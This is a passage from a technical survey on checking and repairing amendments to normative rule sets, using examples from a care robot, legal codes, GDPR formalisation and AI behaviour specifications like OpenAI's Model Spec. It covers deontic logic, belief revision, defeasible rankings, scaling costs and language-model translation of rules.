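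Someone also has to decide which properties to verify. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that eliciting the values of the people affected is not enough to guarantee that such a system is correct. The fire property shows how much can depend on the wording. It requires only that an agent that believes there is a fire attempts to evacuate at some point. If a broken smoke detector kept the agent from believing there was a fire, it would satisfy the property without attempting to evacuate, even if the house were burning.

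### Is the model accurate?

A model checker proves properties of a model, and any model of people is a simplification. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) examines a "consequence engine", a component that predicts the outcomes of a robot's possible actions and uses ethical rules to choose among them. According to Dennis and Slavkovik, the three researchers built a simplified version on a five-by-five grid and checked its decisions. In an extension, they added a model of how a human moves and used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate how likely the robot was to rescue the human from danger. The probabilities differed greatly from those in experiments with the robot, largely because the modelled environment differed from the real one.

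This failure affects some kinds of result more than others. The theorem about social laws compares any two structures that differ only in their transitions, so it also applies to a model and the real system. If the model contains every transition that can really occur, and perhaps some that cannot, then universal properties of the model are also true of the real system. Random plans were therefore a good choice for ETHAN. The real planning software produces only some of the combinations that random plans allow, so a proof that covers all of them covers the real ones too. This guarantee does not extend to the calculated rescue probabilities, because they depend on how often each movement occurs.

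Properties about what remains possible are less safe to rely on, because they may depend on a transition that exists only in the model. Suppose the care robot's staff decide that patients can change their minds, and add a transition from Refusing back to Fallen for when a patient withdraws the refusal. The property "after a fall, the robot can still call a nurse" is now true even with the ban in force, because the robot can call once the patient withdraws the refusal. This seems to describe many patients fairly, but if a patient refuses help and then loses consciousness, the robot can only wait, and the model checker will not report a problem.

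The new transition also hides the conflict between the duty to call and the ban. Together, the two laws still delete both of the robot's transitions out of Refusing, but the transition where the patient withdraws the refusal remains, so the state is no longer stuck and the laws pass the check. In the resulting structure, every patient who refuses help changes their mind in the next step. As in standard deontic logic, the staff have drawn a false conclusion about patients from rules about robots. *Normative System Games* mentions a stricter requirement, that every agent should have at least one transition available in every state. Applying it to the robot in Refusing would reveal the conflict.

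## How can an amendment that fails a check be repaired?

The witness *fall* ∧ *refuse* identifies the case that the care robot's staff wrongly ruled out with their amendment. They still have to decide what the robot should do for a patient who has fallen and refuses help, and change the rules to match.

### Four ways to remove the witness

The old rule *fall* → O *call* clashes with the new rule *refuse* → O ¬*call*. The staff could:

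- narrow the amendment to (*refuse* ∧ ¬*fall*) → O ¬*call*;
- narrow the old rule to (*fall* ∧ ¬*refuse*) → O *call*;
- make both rules defeasible and rank one above the other;
- give up one of the rules.

All of these allow for a patient who falls and refuses help, and all keep the duty to record a refusal. They differ in the robot's duties about calling a nurse:

| Repair | Falls, accepts help | Refuses, has not fallen | Falls and refuses |
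|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the amendment | call | do not call | call |
| Narrow the old rule | call | do not call | do not call |
| Rank the fall rule higher | call | do not call | call |
| Rank the refusal rule higher | call | do not call | do not call |
| Give up the amendment | call | no duty | call |
| Give up the old rule | no duty | do not call | do not call |

Ranking the refusal rule above the fall rule can give different results from narrowing the fall rule to require ¬*refuse*. Suppose a patient is lying unconscious after a fall, and nobody has entered either *refuse* or ¬*refuse* as a fact. Under the narrowed rule, the robot cannot derive O *call*, because it cannot establish ¬*refuse*. Under the ranking it can, because only an established refusal overrides the fall rule. The repairs also differ if the staff later withdraw the refusal rule. A defeasible fall rule then applies as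 it did before the amendment, but a narrowed one stays narrow until someone remembers to edit it.

Staff cannot choose among these repairs by logic alone. A doctor worried about head injuries might narrow the amendment, while a lawyer worried about consent might narrow the old rule. Preferring the smallest change does not help either. Narrowing the amendment preserves every old conclusion, but the staff may have wanted the amendment mainly for patients who fall and would rather be left alone.

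### Giving up a conclusion

The best-known theory of how to give up a conclusion without losing too much else is AGM, named after its creators, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It is now mostly a theory of how beliefs should change. According to *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022), Alchourrón and Makinson first developed it for changes to legal codes, including derogation, which removes a norm from a code. Gärdenfors, who was working on counterfactuals, joined them later.

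AGM theory has three operations. Expansion adds a sentence, contraction removes a conclusion, and revision adds a sentence while keeping the result consistent. To revise by *p*, one first contracts by ¬*p* and then adds *p*. This does nothing for the care robot, because the amendment is already consistent with the old rules, and in that case the theory simply adds it. What the staff need is to contract the enlarged base by ¬(*fall* ∧ *refuse*). Contraction works as follows:

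1. Take everything that the base proves.
2. Find the maximal subsets that do not prove the unwanted conclusion. A subset is maximal if adding any other theorem of the base would bring that conclusion back.
3. Select one or more of these subsets.
4. Keep what the selected subsets have in common.

For the care robot, every maximal subset contains both narrowed rules, because neither applies to a patient who falls and refuses help. Some subsets also contain *fall* → O *call* and others contain *refuse* → O ¬*call*, but none contains both. The staff therefore make their moral choice at step 3, through a "choice function" that somebody has to supply.

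A careless selection can remove a rule that has nothing to do with the clash. For example, some maximal subsets lack the recording rule, *refuse* → O *record*. The enlarged base proves ¬(*fall* ∧ *refuse*), so it also proves the conditional "if the recording rule holds, then ¬(*fall* ∧ *refuse*)". A subset that keeps this conditional cannot also keep the recording rule, because together they would prove ¬(*fall* ∧ *refuse*) again.

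Sven Ove Hansson's version of contraction avoids this by working with the written rules instead of everything they prove. It finds each minimal set of rules that proves the unwanted conclusion and deletes at least one rule from each set. Here the only such set is the fall rule and the refusal rule, so the recording rule stays. But deleting the fall rule also removes the duty to call for patients who want help. Maranhão's refinement operator prevents this loss by splitting the rule in two and deleting only one half. The staff would first add (*fall* ∧ *refuse*) → O *call* and (*fall* ∧ ¬*refuse*) → O *call*, which both follow from the old rule, and then delete the old rule and the first of the new rules.

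Courts face the same kind of choice, and sometimes the best thing to change is a definition. Maranhão and colleagues discuss police who find a mobile phone during a court-ordered search. The order lets them inspect property, which includes stored data, but they need a separate order to intercept communications. A stored text message seems to be both stored data and communication, so the rules both permit and forbid the police to read it. Deleting any one of five rules or definitions would remove the conflict. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice treated such messages as communication in 2014 and as stored data in 2016. In a similar case about searches during an arrest, the US Supreme Court kept the definitions and made an exception for the digital contents of phones. Maranhão and colleagues argue that a formal model should leave all these options open because the law does too. That seems right,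 but such a model can't help a court, or a care robot's staff, choose between them.

### Why rules are harder to contract than beliefs

Recovery is the most disputed of AGM theory's postulates for contraction. It requires that removing a conclusion and then adding it back also restores everything else lost in the removal. The care robot's two narrowed rules satisfy it. If ¬(*fall* ∧ *refuse*) is added back, a patient who has fallen cannot be refusing help, so the narrowed fall rule again requires a call after every fall.

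*AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules* (Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2016) applies the postulates to rules, represented as pairs of a condition and a result. In two of the logics it considers, the five main postulates for contraction contradict one another. The postulates are compatible in a logic that allows reasoning by cases, which these two do not.

The care robot example shows why recovery can fail. Suppose the staff withdraw the duty to call when a patient falls and refuses help, keep it when a patient falls and does not refuse, and later reinstate the withdrawn part. Recovery requires this to restore the original rule, under which a fall alone is enough. But a robot that knows only that the patient has fallen cannot apply either half of the rule unless it can reason that one of them must apply. The postulates for revision do not require recovery, and they remain consistent in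 all three logics.

In *Changing Legal Systems*, Governatori and Rotolo raise the more basic objection that belief change ignores which rule produces which conclusion. In their example, anyone with a high income must pay the top rate of tax, and Nino has a high income. They remove the conclusion that his income is high and build a new set of rules from the remaining conclusions. The new rules require everyone to pay the top rate, whatever they earn, even though only the evidence about one taxpayer had changed.

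They also point out that contraction should only remove conclusions, but with defeasible rules it can add them. If a patient has fallen and refuses help, and the staff have not ranked the two rules, the robot has no duty either way. If contraction then removes the conclusion that the patient refuses help, the robot gains a duty to call. Their verdict on belief change was negative, but *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic* (Rotolo, 2010) softened it by showing that revising the written rules can capture significant aspects of legal change under some restrictions.

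### From the start or from now on

Governatori and Rotolo were trying to model two ways of removing a norm. Annulment removes it from the start, along with all its effects. Abrogation usually removes it only for the future, so what it brought about in the past still stands. (Lawyers do not use these words uniformly.)

Suppose the staff rank the refusal rule above the fall rule in May and withdraw the refusal rule on 1 June. On 10 May a patient falls and refuses help, and the robot calls nobody. In July an auditor asks whether the robot broke a rule. The robot followed the rules if the staff abrogated the refusal rule, but if they annulled it, the fall rule required a call on 10 May. The rules for July are the same in either case, so the auditor cannot answer the question by checking only the current rule base.

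Side effects make repair harder. In an example from Governatori and Rotolo, a 2006 rule classifies people with incomes below 5,000 euros as needy, and another gives needy people free council housing. In 2007 the legislature lowers the threshold to 3,000 euros and grants needy people medical aid. Someone with an income of 4,000 euros may have a good claim to keep the housing. But if the old classification survived, that person would also qualify for medical aid, which the legislature did not intend. So neither keeping all the effects of the old rule nor cancelling them all gives the right result.

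In the second part of the work, Governatori and Rotolo add time to defeasible logic. They treat a legal system as a series of versions, each with its own timeline. A question about duties must then specify both the date of the version and the date of the duty. For example, the auditor would ask what the July version required on 10 May. That version still contains the refusal rule for dates before June if the rule was abrogated, but not if it was annulled.

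### Changing only the ranking

Someone who cannot change the rules may still be able to argue about which of them prevails. In *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) study repairs that change only this ranking and leave every rule and fact as it is. In one of their examples, a couple with cystic fibrosis wants assisted reproduction to have a healthy child. An Italian statute allows it only in cases of sterility, and they are not sterile, but standard medical practice in 15 EU countries supports their request. The Italian court ranks the statute above the medical practice and refuses, and the European Court of Human Rights reverses the ranking.

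Lawyers traditionally rank rules by three principles, preferring the rule from the higher authority, the later rule, or the more specific one. For the care robot, the later rule is the duty to respect refusals. Neither rule is more specific, since some patients fall without refusing help and others refuse it without falling. If the duty to respect refusals comes from a statute and the duty to call comes from the nursing home's own policy, the refusal rule also has the higher authority. But the principles can favour different rules, as when a new general statute conflicts with an older, more specific one, and Maranhão and colleagues find no fixed criterion for such cases.

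A new ranking cannot always produce the desired result. It cannot establish a conclusion that no chain of rules leads to, or remove one supported by a chain of rules that nothing could oppose. For example, no ranking will remove the duty to record a refusal, because the care robot has no rule against recording. The staff can use a ranking to obtain either O *call* or O ¬*call*, because each has a rule in favour and a rule against.

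With longer chains of rules, it is hard to find out whether a suitable ranking exists. Governatori and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, like that of finding a social law that achieves an objective. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into rules:

1. Each yes-or-no question in the puzzle gets a rule for "yes" and a rule for "no". A ranking can establish at most one of the two answers.
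2. Each line of the puzzle gets rules by which any answer that satisfies the line counts as support for it.
3. A final set of rules supports a conclusion *p* whenever some line lacks support.

A ranking that makes *p* fail exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for finding one would solve all puzzles of this kind quickly.

They also state a simpler result, that if a chain of rules leads to a conclusion that does not depend on a contradiction, some ranking will establish that conclusion. This is not quite right, because their definition of dependence misses some contradictions. Suppose a conclusion requires both that a relative agrees and that no relative agrees. A relative agrees if the son or the daughter does, and there are defeasible rules for and against each of them agreeing. No ranking can satisfy both requirements, but the definition misses the contradiction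 because it covers only cases where one particular person's agreement is indispensable, and here either child's would be enough. A team should therefore compute the robot's conclusions under the new ranking rather than assume that a successful ranking exists.

### When the rules come from different people

A ranking resolves a conflict the same way every time, but the nursing home, the patients and the law may each deserve priority in different circumstances. Jiminy is a proposed component that weighs the norms of several stakeholders when a system faces a moral decision.

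*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) uses the example of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. Under the family's norms, it should alert the parents but not the police. The manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy unless the law requires a report. The law in this example requires the home to alert the police. The teenager could argue that medical use is not illegal, but an observation that the smoking is recreational defeats this argument.

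A program then looks for sets of arguments that do not attack one another and that together answer every attack from outside the set. It finds two, one containing the legal argument for alerting the police and the other containing the family's and the manufacturer's arguments against it. To choose between them, Jiminy compares the values that each set promotes, using a ranking with legality at the top and health at the bottom. Both sets promote health, so comparing their least important values produces a tie. Another method is to check whether each value on one side has a match on the other that is at least as important. This method favours alerting the police, because legality outranks every other value. The result therefore depends on the method of comparison as well as the ranking.

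*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes two steps to try before any ranking. Jiminy first checks how the stakeholders' arguments affect one another, which may already resolve the dilemma. If not, it combines their norms, since these may together support arguments that no stakeholder could make alone. For the care robot, a doctor's norm might classify a patient with a head injury as confused, and under a legal norm a confused patient's refusal might not be binding. Together, these norms defeat the refusal rule for such patients. If both steps fail, Jiminy applies context-dependent rules about whose norms take precedence, though this can still leave a tie.

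This suits conflicts that nobody foresaw, and the arguments also serve as an explanation of the decision. But somebody has to write the rules of precedence, which are as open to dispute as the ranking of two rules about calling a nurse. The stakeholders also have to describe the sensitive situations in advance. Liao and colleagues accept this limit and suggest amending the norms offline when a new kind of situation comes up. Those amendments would also need to be checked.

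### A repair can cause a new conflict

Most repairs in the SLEEC case studies added a rule. Suppose the care robot's staff narrow the old rule, so that the robot does not call a nurse for a patient who falls and refuses help. They do not want to abandon such a patient, so they add a duty to stay:

- (*fall* ∧ *refuse*) → O *stay*

Suppose the rule base also contains an older rule, under which the robot must leave if another patient's alarm goes off:

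- *alarm* → O ¬*stay*

The same reasoning that exposed the flaw in the original amendment shows that the repaired base proves ¬(*fall* ∧ *refuse* ∧ *alarm*). The robot would conclude from an alarm that no patient has both fallen and refused help.

If the staff repeated the earlier check over {*fall*, *refuse*}, the repair would pass, because every combination of falling and refusing is still possible as long as no alarm goes off. The witness appears only if they also protect *alarm*. That word had nothing to do with the original amendment, but it became relevant when the repair introduced a duty to stay, which an old rule already restricted.

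### A procedure for one amendment

The staff can combine the checks in the following order, which leaves most of the expensive ones until later:

1. Choose the protected vocabulary. It should include the conditions of the new rules and of every old rule about the same actions. Choosing it before running any check removes the temptation to drop a word that produces an awkward witness.
2. Find a model of the old rule base. If there is none, repair the old base first.
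3. Set aside explicit definitions of new words, after checking that each word has only one definition and that no definitions form a circle.
4. Ask a theorem prover for a contradiction in the enlarged base, and ask a model finder for a model in which the condition of each new rule is true.
5. Test whether the amendment is conservative over the protected vocabulary. Try a locality test first. If it fails, try to extend every old model, or search for witnesses case by case.
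6. If the amendment edits, deletes or ranks rules, or if any rules are defeasible, compare the conclusions before and after it. Look for both gained and lost duties in every case that the change can affect.
7. If the rules have deadlines, search for situational conflicts. If they govern several agents, use a model checker to test the properties that should survive.
8. Show every witness, lost duty and counterexample to people who know the setting, such as nurses, patients and a lawyer. They decide whether each one is an intended change, a case that cannot occur, or damage. If it is damage, they choose a repair, write down their reasons, decide whether the change also applies to the past, and add the case to the stored tests. The repaired amendment then goes back to step 1.

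## How far do the checks scale to realistic rule sets?

The care robot has three rules about one patient, so a person can find the witness by hand. A robot in a real nursing home would need many more rules. *The DAPRECO knowledge base* (Robaldo, Bartolini and Lenzini, 2020) represents the GDPR alone as 966 formulas. Of these, 271 state obligations and 76 state permissions. The other 619 are constitutive rules, which define the terms that the obligations use. For example, one makes processing personal data lawful if the person has consented to it.

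The formulas are also longer than the care robot's rules. For example, the duty to make electronic privacy icons machine-readable has a condition with a dozen parts.

An example in Robaldo and colleagues shows how an amendment to such a base can go wrong. Under the GDPR, children aged 16 or over can consent to online services processing their data, but a member state may lower the age to as little as 13. A default rule therefore sets the age at 16 unless an exception holds. If France lowers the age to 14, the base gains a rule that sets the age at 14 for French companies. As printed, the new rule does not establish the exception, so both rules apply to a French company and the age of consent is both 16 and 14. The full knowledge base may contain the missing step, but a consistency check could find such a fault only if the facts included a French company.

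Rule sets for language models are of a similar size. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) divides OpenAI's Model Spec, an ordinary-English document about how the company's models should behave, into 405 rules.

| Rule base | Size | Checks reported |
|---|---|---|
| Data-protection example of Benzmüller and colleagues | 5 axioms | consistency; a prover found a contradiction within milliseconds |
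| SLEEC rules of Feng and colleagues | 9 sets of 15 to 39 rules | five checks, under a minute per set |
| Model Spec, as divided by Xie and colleagues | 405 rules in English | search for conflicts by a language model, for $55.62 |
| GDPR, as formalised by Robaldo and colleagues | 966 formulas | none |

The largest solver-checked set in the table has 39 rules, and nobody tested any of the four sets for conservative extension. Whether the checks would work on larger sets depends on the number of rule combinations, the logic used, the modelled environment and the human labour required.

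### Combinations of rules

A set of 39 rules contains 741 pairs and 9,139 triples. A fortieth rule adds only 39 new pairs and 741 new triples. In classical logic, if the old rules had no conflicts, only combinations that include the new rule need checking, because adding a rule cannot make the others conflict with each other.

The 966 GDPR formulas form 466,095 pairs and about 150 million triples. At one millisecond per test, checking every triple would take about 42 hours. Adding one formula would create a new triple for each existing pair, and checking only those would take less than eight minutes.

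Checking triples may not be enough. A fact may trigger a duty only through a chain of constitutive rules, so a clash between two duties can involve five or six formulas. There are about seven trillion groups of five, and testing them all at the same speed would take more than two centuries.

A solver avoids this problem by checking all the rules at once. If it shows that a case is consistent with the whole base, no combination of rules, however large, conflicts in that case. If the case is inconsistent, the proof shows which rules are responsible. N-Check works this way. The number of combinations therefore matters mainly to people who compare rules by eye and to tools that compare them in pairs. The number of factual cases, however, doubles with each yes-or-no condition.

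### The cost of the logic

Testing for conservative extension takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, even in ALC. That bound describes only the hardest rule bases of each size, so it doesn't show that checking a thousand realistic rules is infeasible. The proofs use rule bases constructed to be hard, and a nursing home has no reason to write rules like those.

Most of a large base is also irrelevant to any one amendment. Ontology engineers use a technique called module extraction to find the part that matters. One version applies the "false" locality test to each rule:

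1. Make a list of the protected words.
2. In every rule, replace each word that is not on the list with "false".
3. If the result is not a truth of logic, add the original rule to the module and its words to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no more rules enter.

Setting the unlisted words to false in every world turns any model of the module into a model of the whole base. The module therefore proves exactly the same statements about the protected words as the whole base does.

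Suppose the protected vocabulary is {*fall*, *refuse*} and the care robot's base also contains a thousand rules about medicines, meals and alarms, each with a condition that includes a word outside that vocabulary. The rule *fall* → O *call* enters the module because, with *call* treated as false, it imposes a duty to bring about something false, which is not a truth of logic. The two rules about refusals enter for the same reason. The rule *alarm* → O ¬*stay* stays out because its condition becomes false, as do the thousand others. The staff can then run the computationally demanding test on just three rules.

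Extracting the module takes little computation. With the syntactic version of the test, each pass takes time roughly proportional to the length of the base, and there cannot be many more passes than rules. But extraction does not always help. If an amendment states that *pandemic* is true, that sentence enters the module and can bring in every rule of the pandemic protocol.

Scaling also depends on the choice of logic. Robaldo and colleagues use a form of input/output logic, which treats norms as pairs of a condition and a result. They note that its computational complexity is lower than that of deontic logics based on possible worlds. In Maher's defeasible logic, drawing conclusions from a single set of facts takes linear time. But these results concern drawing conclusions from a rule base, which is easier than showing that an amendment adds no new ones.

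### States of the environment

For a model checker, the size of the environment can matter more than the number of rules. The care robot's model has four states for one patient. If the robot looks after 20 patients and can attend to only one at a time, their situations affect one another, so the model has to cover all of them together, which takes 4^20 states, or about 1.1 trillion.

Tracking time adds even more states. If the ban on calling lasts 30 minutes and the model counts the minutes since a refusal, the state Refusing becomes 31 states. Each patient then has 34 states, and for 20 patients the total number of states has 31 digits.

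Modellers can often shrink these numbers by merging states whose differences don't affect the property. If the rules treat all patients alike, the original four-state model can record how many patients are in each state instead of which ones. For 20 patients this leaves 1,771 states. To check that the robot can still call a nurse for a particular patient after a fall, the model can track that patient separately and count the other 19, which takes 6,160 states.

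This works less well for rules about consent, because patients differ in what they have agreed to and only those with the same consent profile can be counted together.

A social law adds no states to the model, but an amendment that introduces a new condition, such as whether a relative is visiting, may require a larger model.

### Human labour

The checks can run only after people have written the rules in a formal language. *The DAPRECO knowledge base* reports that its first author built the 966 formulas in about four months, or roughly 11 per working day, with the help of an editing tool. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal evidence from large projects that an experienced coder can formalise only four or five pages of law a day, with a serious risk of burnout. Feng and colleagues' study took 140 hours to prepare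 and evaluate, or about 36 minutes per rule.

Someone then has to check that the formulas mean what the law means, and lawyers may disagree about that. Robaldo and colleagues illustrate this with three invented court rulings on whether unauthorised access to personal data is a data breach. An Italian court holds that it is, a Spanish court holds that it is only if there is a further breach of security, and a French court makes an exception for security tests. The knowledge base can store all three but marks them as alternatives. If the Italian and Spanish rules were read as ordinary implications, they would together prove that nobody ever gains unauthorised access, which is the same kind of false conclusion as the one about patients who fall and refuse help.

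Each combination of rulings on the disputed questions is in effect a separate rule base. Ten questions with three possible answers each give 59,049 combinations, and an amendment could pass the checks under one but fail under another.

People also have to read what the checks produce. When a rule set allows an undesirable behaviour, the newer version of Feng and colleagues' tool, in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, lists the existing rules that mention the events involved, so people can decide whether to edit a rule or add one. In the small trial, the list helped when it contained three rules, but was little better than reading the entire set when it contained nine. A tool that finds more problems in a larger rule base could therefore give users more reading than they can manage.

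### Translation by language models

Language models could reduce the work of formalisation. Horner and colleagues used several models to translate parts of an Australian telecommunications code into defeasible deontic logic. They scored each translation on six questions, including whether it covered the whole text, confused permissions with obligations, or got the conditions right. They describe the match with experts' versions as promising, but some of the errors they report would be hard to find with a logical check.

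In one example, the code forbids a supplier from closing a customer's complaint except in certain circumstances, such as when the customer consents. The model translated each exception as a permission to close the complaint but left out the ban. The result is consistent, since permissions alone cannot conflict. It would be more likely to pass a consistency check than the correct version, which has one more rule that could cause a conflict.

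In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) use five AI agents to formalize GDPR rules. One agent drafts a scenario, a formal rule and the relevant facts, and the other four each score a different aspect of the draft, such as its logic or legal correctness. If the average score is above 70 out of 100, the draft goes to human reviewers. Human review is needed because a draft with three perfect scores and a zero for legal correctness would average 75 and still pass.

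Nguyen and colleagues report that the models do well when a rule has explicit triggers but have trouble with absolute rights, narrow exceptions and duties that people break by doing nothing. They also confuse a right with the procedure that protects it. The errors come mainly from how the models represent the law, not from faulty logic.

The care robot shows how misleading a proof about such a translation can be. Suppose the staff write: "If a patient refuses help, the robot must not call a nurse, and it must record the refusal." A language model might treat the record as a condition of a valid refusal and translate the ban as:

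- (*refuse* ∧ *record*) → O ¬*call*

The intended amendment, *refuse* → O ¬*call*, fails the test over {*fall*, *refuse*}, but the rule the staff actually tested passes. Under that rule, a patient can fall and refuse help without contradiction as long as the robot fails to record the refusal. The proof of conservative extension would be correct, but the staff would mistakenly apply its result to their intended amendment and conclude that it was harmless.

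Even careful people can translate the same sentence differently. Troquard and colleagues discuss the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". Many readers infer that Ana does not attend if she is in Rome, but the sentence leaves that open, since she might join remotely. The same ambiguity affects the rule that the robot must call a nurse after a fall unless the patient refuses help. On the weaker reading, the rule leaves open whether the robot must call for patients who refuse. On the stronger reading, the robot has no duty to call for them. If the base also contains *bleeding* → O *call*, the stronger reading, unlike the weaker one, implies that no patient falls, refuses help and bleeds.

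One way to detect unreliable translations is to generate several and compare them. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) presents VeriMed, which has a language model translate medical device requirements into logic repeatedly and uses a solver to test whether the versions are equivalent. Mitsui (2026) reports in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* that 12 of 64 requirements received more than one distinct translation in five attempts. Mitsui also reports that 44% of pairs of translations agreed. This figure cannot cover all pairs for the same requirement, because the 52 requirements with only one distinct translation would alone bring it above 80%.

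Neither figure measures accuracy, because there is usually no correct formal version to compare with. If the translations differ, at least one is wrong or the requirement is ambiguous, but even if they agree, they may all contain the same mistake. Mitsui cites work by Richter and Papadakis on programming tasks with vague instructions, in which models tended to settle on one reading and repeat it. On one benchmark, that reading was wrong for 18% to 32% of tasks.

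Looking for a case that separates two readings may be more useful. Mitsui does this for programs. A language model writes two versions that differ on one named point, and Mitsui keeps an input only if the versions give different results. A person then chooses the right result without reading any code. Two language models found such an input for 92.5% of 40 tasks, and the input tested the intended point in 85% or 90%, depending on the model. For rules in logic, a solver could search for a case that one translation allows and the other excludes. For the two readings of "unless", it would find the bleeding patient, and a nurse could judge that case immediately.

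### Conflicts in published behaviour specifications

AI developers publish long documents about how their models should behave, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The Model Spec is written in ordinary English, although OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The Spec has no inference rules that determine which sentences follow from it, so nobody can prove that an amendment to it is a conservative extension.

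The Spec has something like a ranking of defeasible rules. Each section has one of five levels of authority, and when instructions conflict, the higher level takes precedence. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) explains that the overall goals are too broad to settle what a model should do when those goals conflict. The levels do not resolve conflicts between two principles on the same level.

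Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such clashes by examining how models behave. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, sampled 150,000 pairs, and had language models write requests that force a choice between the values in each pair. In one request, a user wants an exciting story, with no moral lesson, about 14-year-old shoplifters. The sample covers less than 3% of the possible pairs, but it produced more than 300,000 distinct scenarios.

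Twelve models answered each request. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and the spread of the scores measured disagreement. In more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged substantially.

The researchers then had three language models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Spec. The judges found fault with all five answers in 9.7% of the scenarios where the five models disagreed strongly, compared with 0.7% of those where the models disagreed little. If very different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could obey them. In some of these scenarios, Zhang and colleagues found what they consider direct contradictions, such as between assuming that users mean well and withholding potentially dangerous information.

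This is useful for finding places to look, but it is weak evidence of a conflict in any one case, because a sixth answer might succeed where five failed. The judges also agreed only moderately, and if one judge's objection is enough, the figure rises from 9.7% to 49.4%.

Xie and colleagues add that models may disagree because of their training, even where the text is clear. A contradiction can also go undetected if all the models resolve it in the same way. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reduces this risk by using judges from different companies, since models from one family share biases. The paper describes checking every interaction between rules by hand as an enormous effort, and uses disagreement over real conversations to find the passages that need work.

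Xie and colleagues instead search the text itself. They argue that translation into logic would lose the distinctions between "must", "should" and "may", and between defaults and exceptions. This seems a better argument against automatic translation than against logic, since defeasible deontic logic can express many of these distinctions. Their method, VeriSpec, leaves the rules in English and has four main steps:

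1. A language model splits the Spec into 405 rules, each with a condition, a required behaviour, a level of authority and any examples or exceptions needed to interpret it.
2. The rules are sorted by level and topic into 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules.
3. A language model reads each group five times. To report a conflict, it must describe a situation in which two rules apply, explain why no answer satisfies both, and show that the surrounding text does not resolve the problem.
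4. Two people review each report.

The 405 rules form 81,810 pairs. Only 27,589 of these are on the same level, and the grouping reduces the work to 160 requests. The language model flagged 13 conflicts, and the reviewers accepted five. When the researchers didn't require the three-part argument, they got 221 reports, of which only three were real. Giving a model the whole Spec at once produced no real conflicts, partly because the model missed exceptions stated nearby.

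In one accepted conflict, a developer's program requests a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule requires the model to return only the translation, while another requires it to point out false premises. In another accepted but more doubtful case, a parent describes putting a child at risk and asks to be told she is not a bad mother. One rule permits politeness that avoids making certain worries about self-image worse, and the other forbids flattery. A model can obey both rules by not flattering her, because not using a permission doesn't violate it. In standard deontic logic, however, a permission and a ban on the same act contradict each other, so even the count of five depends on the definition of conflict.

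The search covers only conflicts between two rules on the same level, and nobody knows how many of those it missed. Language models can overlook conflicts when they compare texts. Mitsui describes a new rule that models applied more widely than its author intended, so they wrote programs that broke an earlier decision. When the models compared the texts of the two rules, they found no conflict in any of five attempts, but running the program on a stored input exposed the conflict. This was the only pair of rules in the study to cause such damage, so we can't infer from it how common the problem is.

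Running VeriSpec on the whole Spec cost $55.62, or about $1.74 per group, so checking only the groups that an amendment affects might cost a few dollars. Xie and colleagues leave this incremental checking to future work. It would also look only for contradictions, so it would miss an amendment that changes what a model should do in old cases without causing one.

Stored tests could catch some of these changes. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Spec, and each prompt comes with a short description of a compliant answer. OpenAI uses them to measure whether its models follow the Spec, but a team could also judge the same answers under the old and new versions of the Spec and look for changed verdicts. However, each prompt tests a single clause, and 225 clauses form 25,200 pairs, so most interactions between clauses would remain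 untested.
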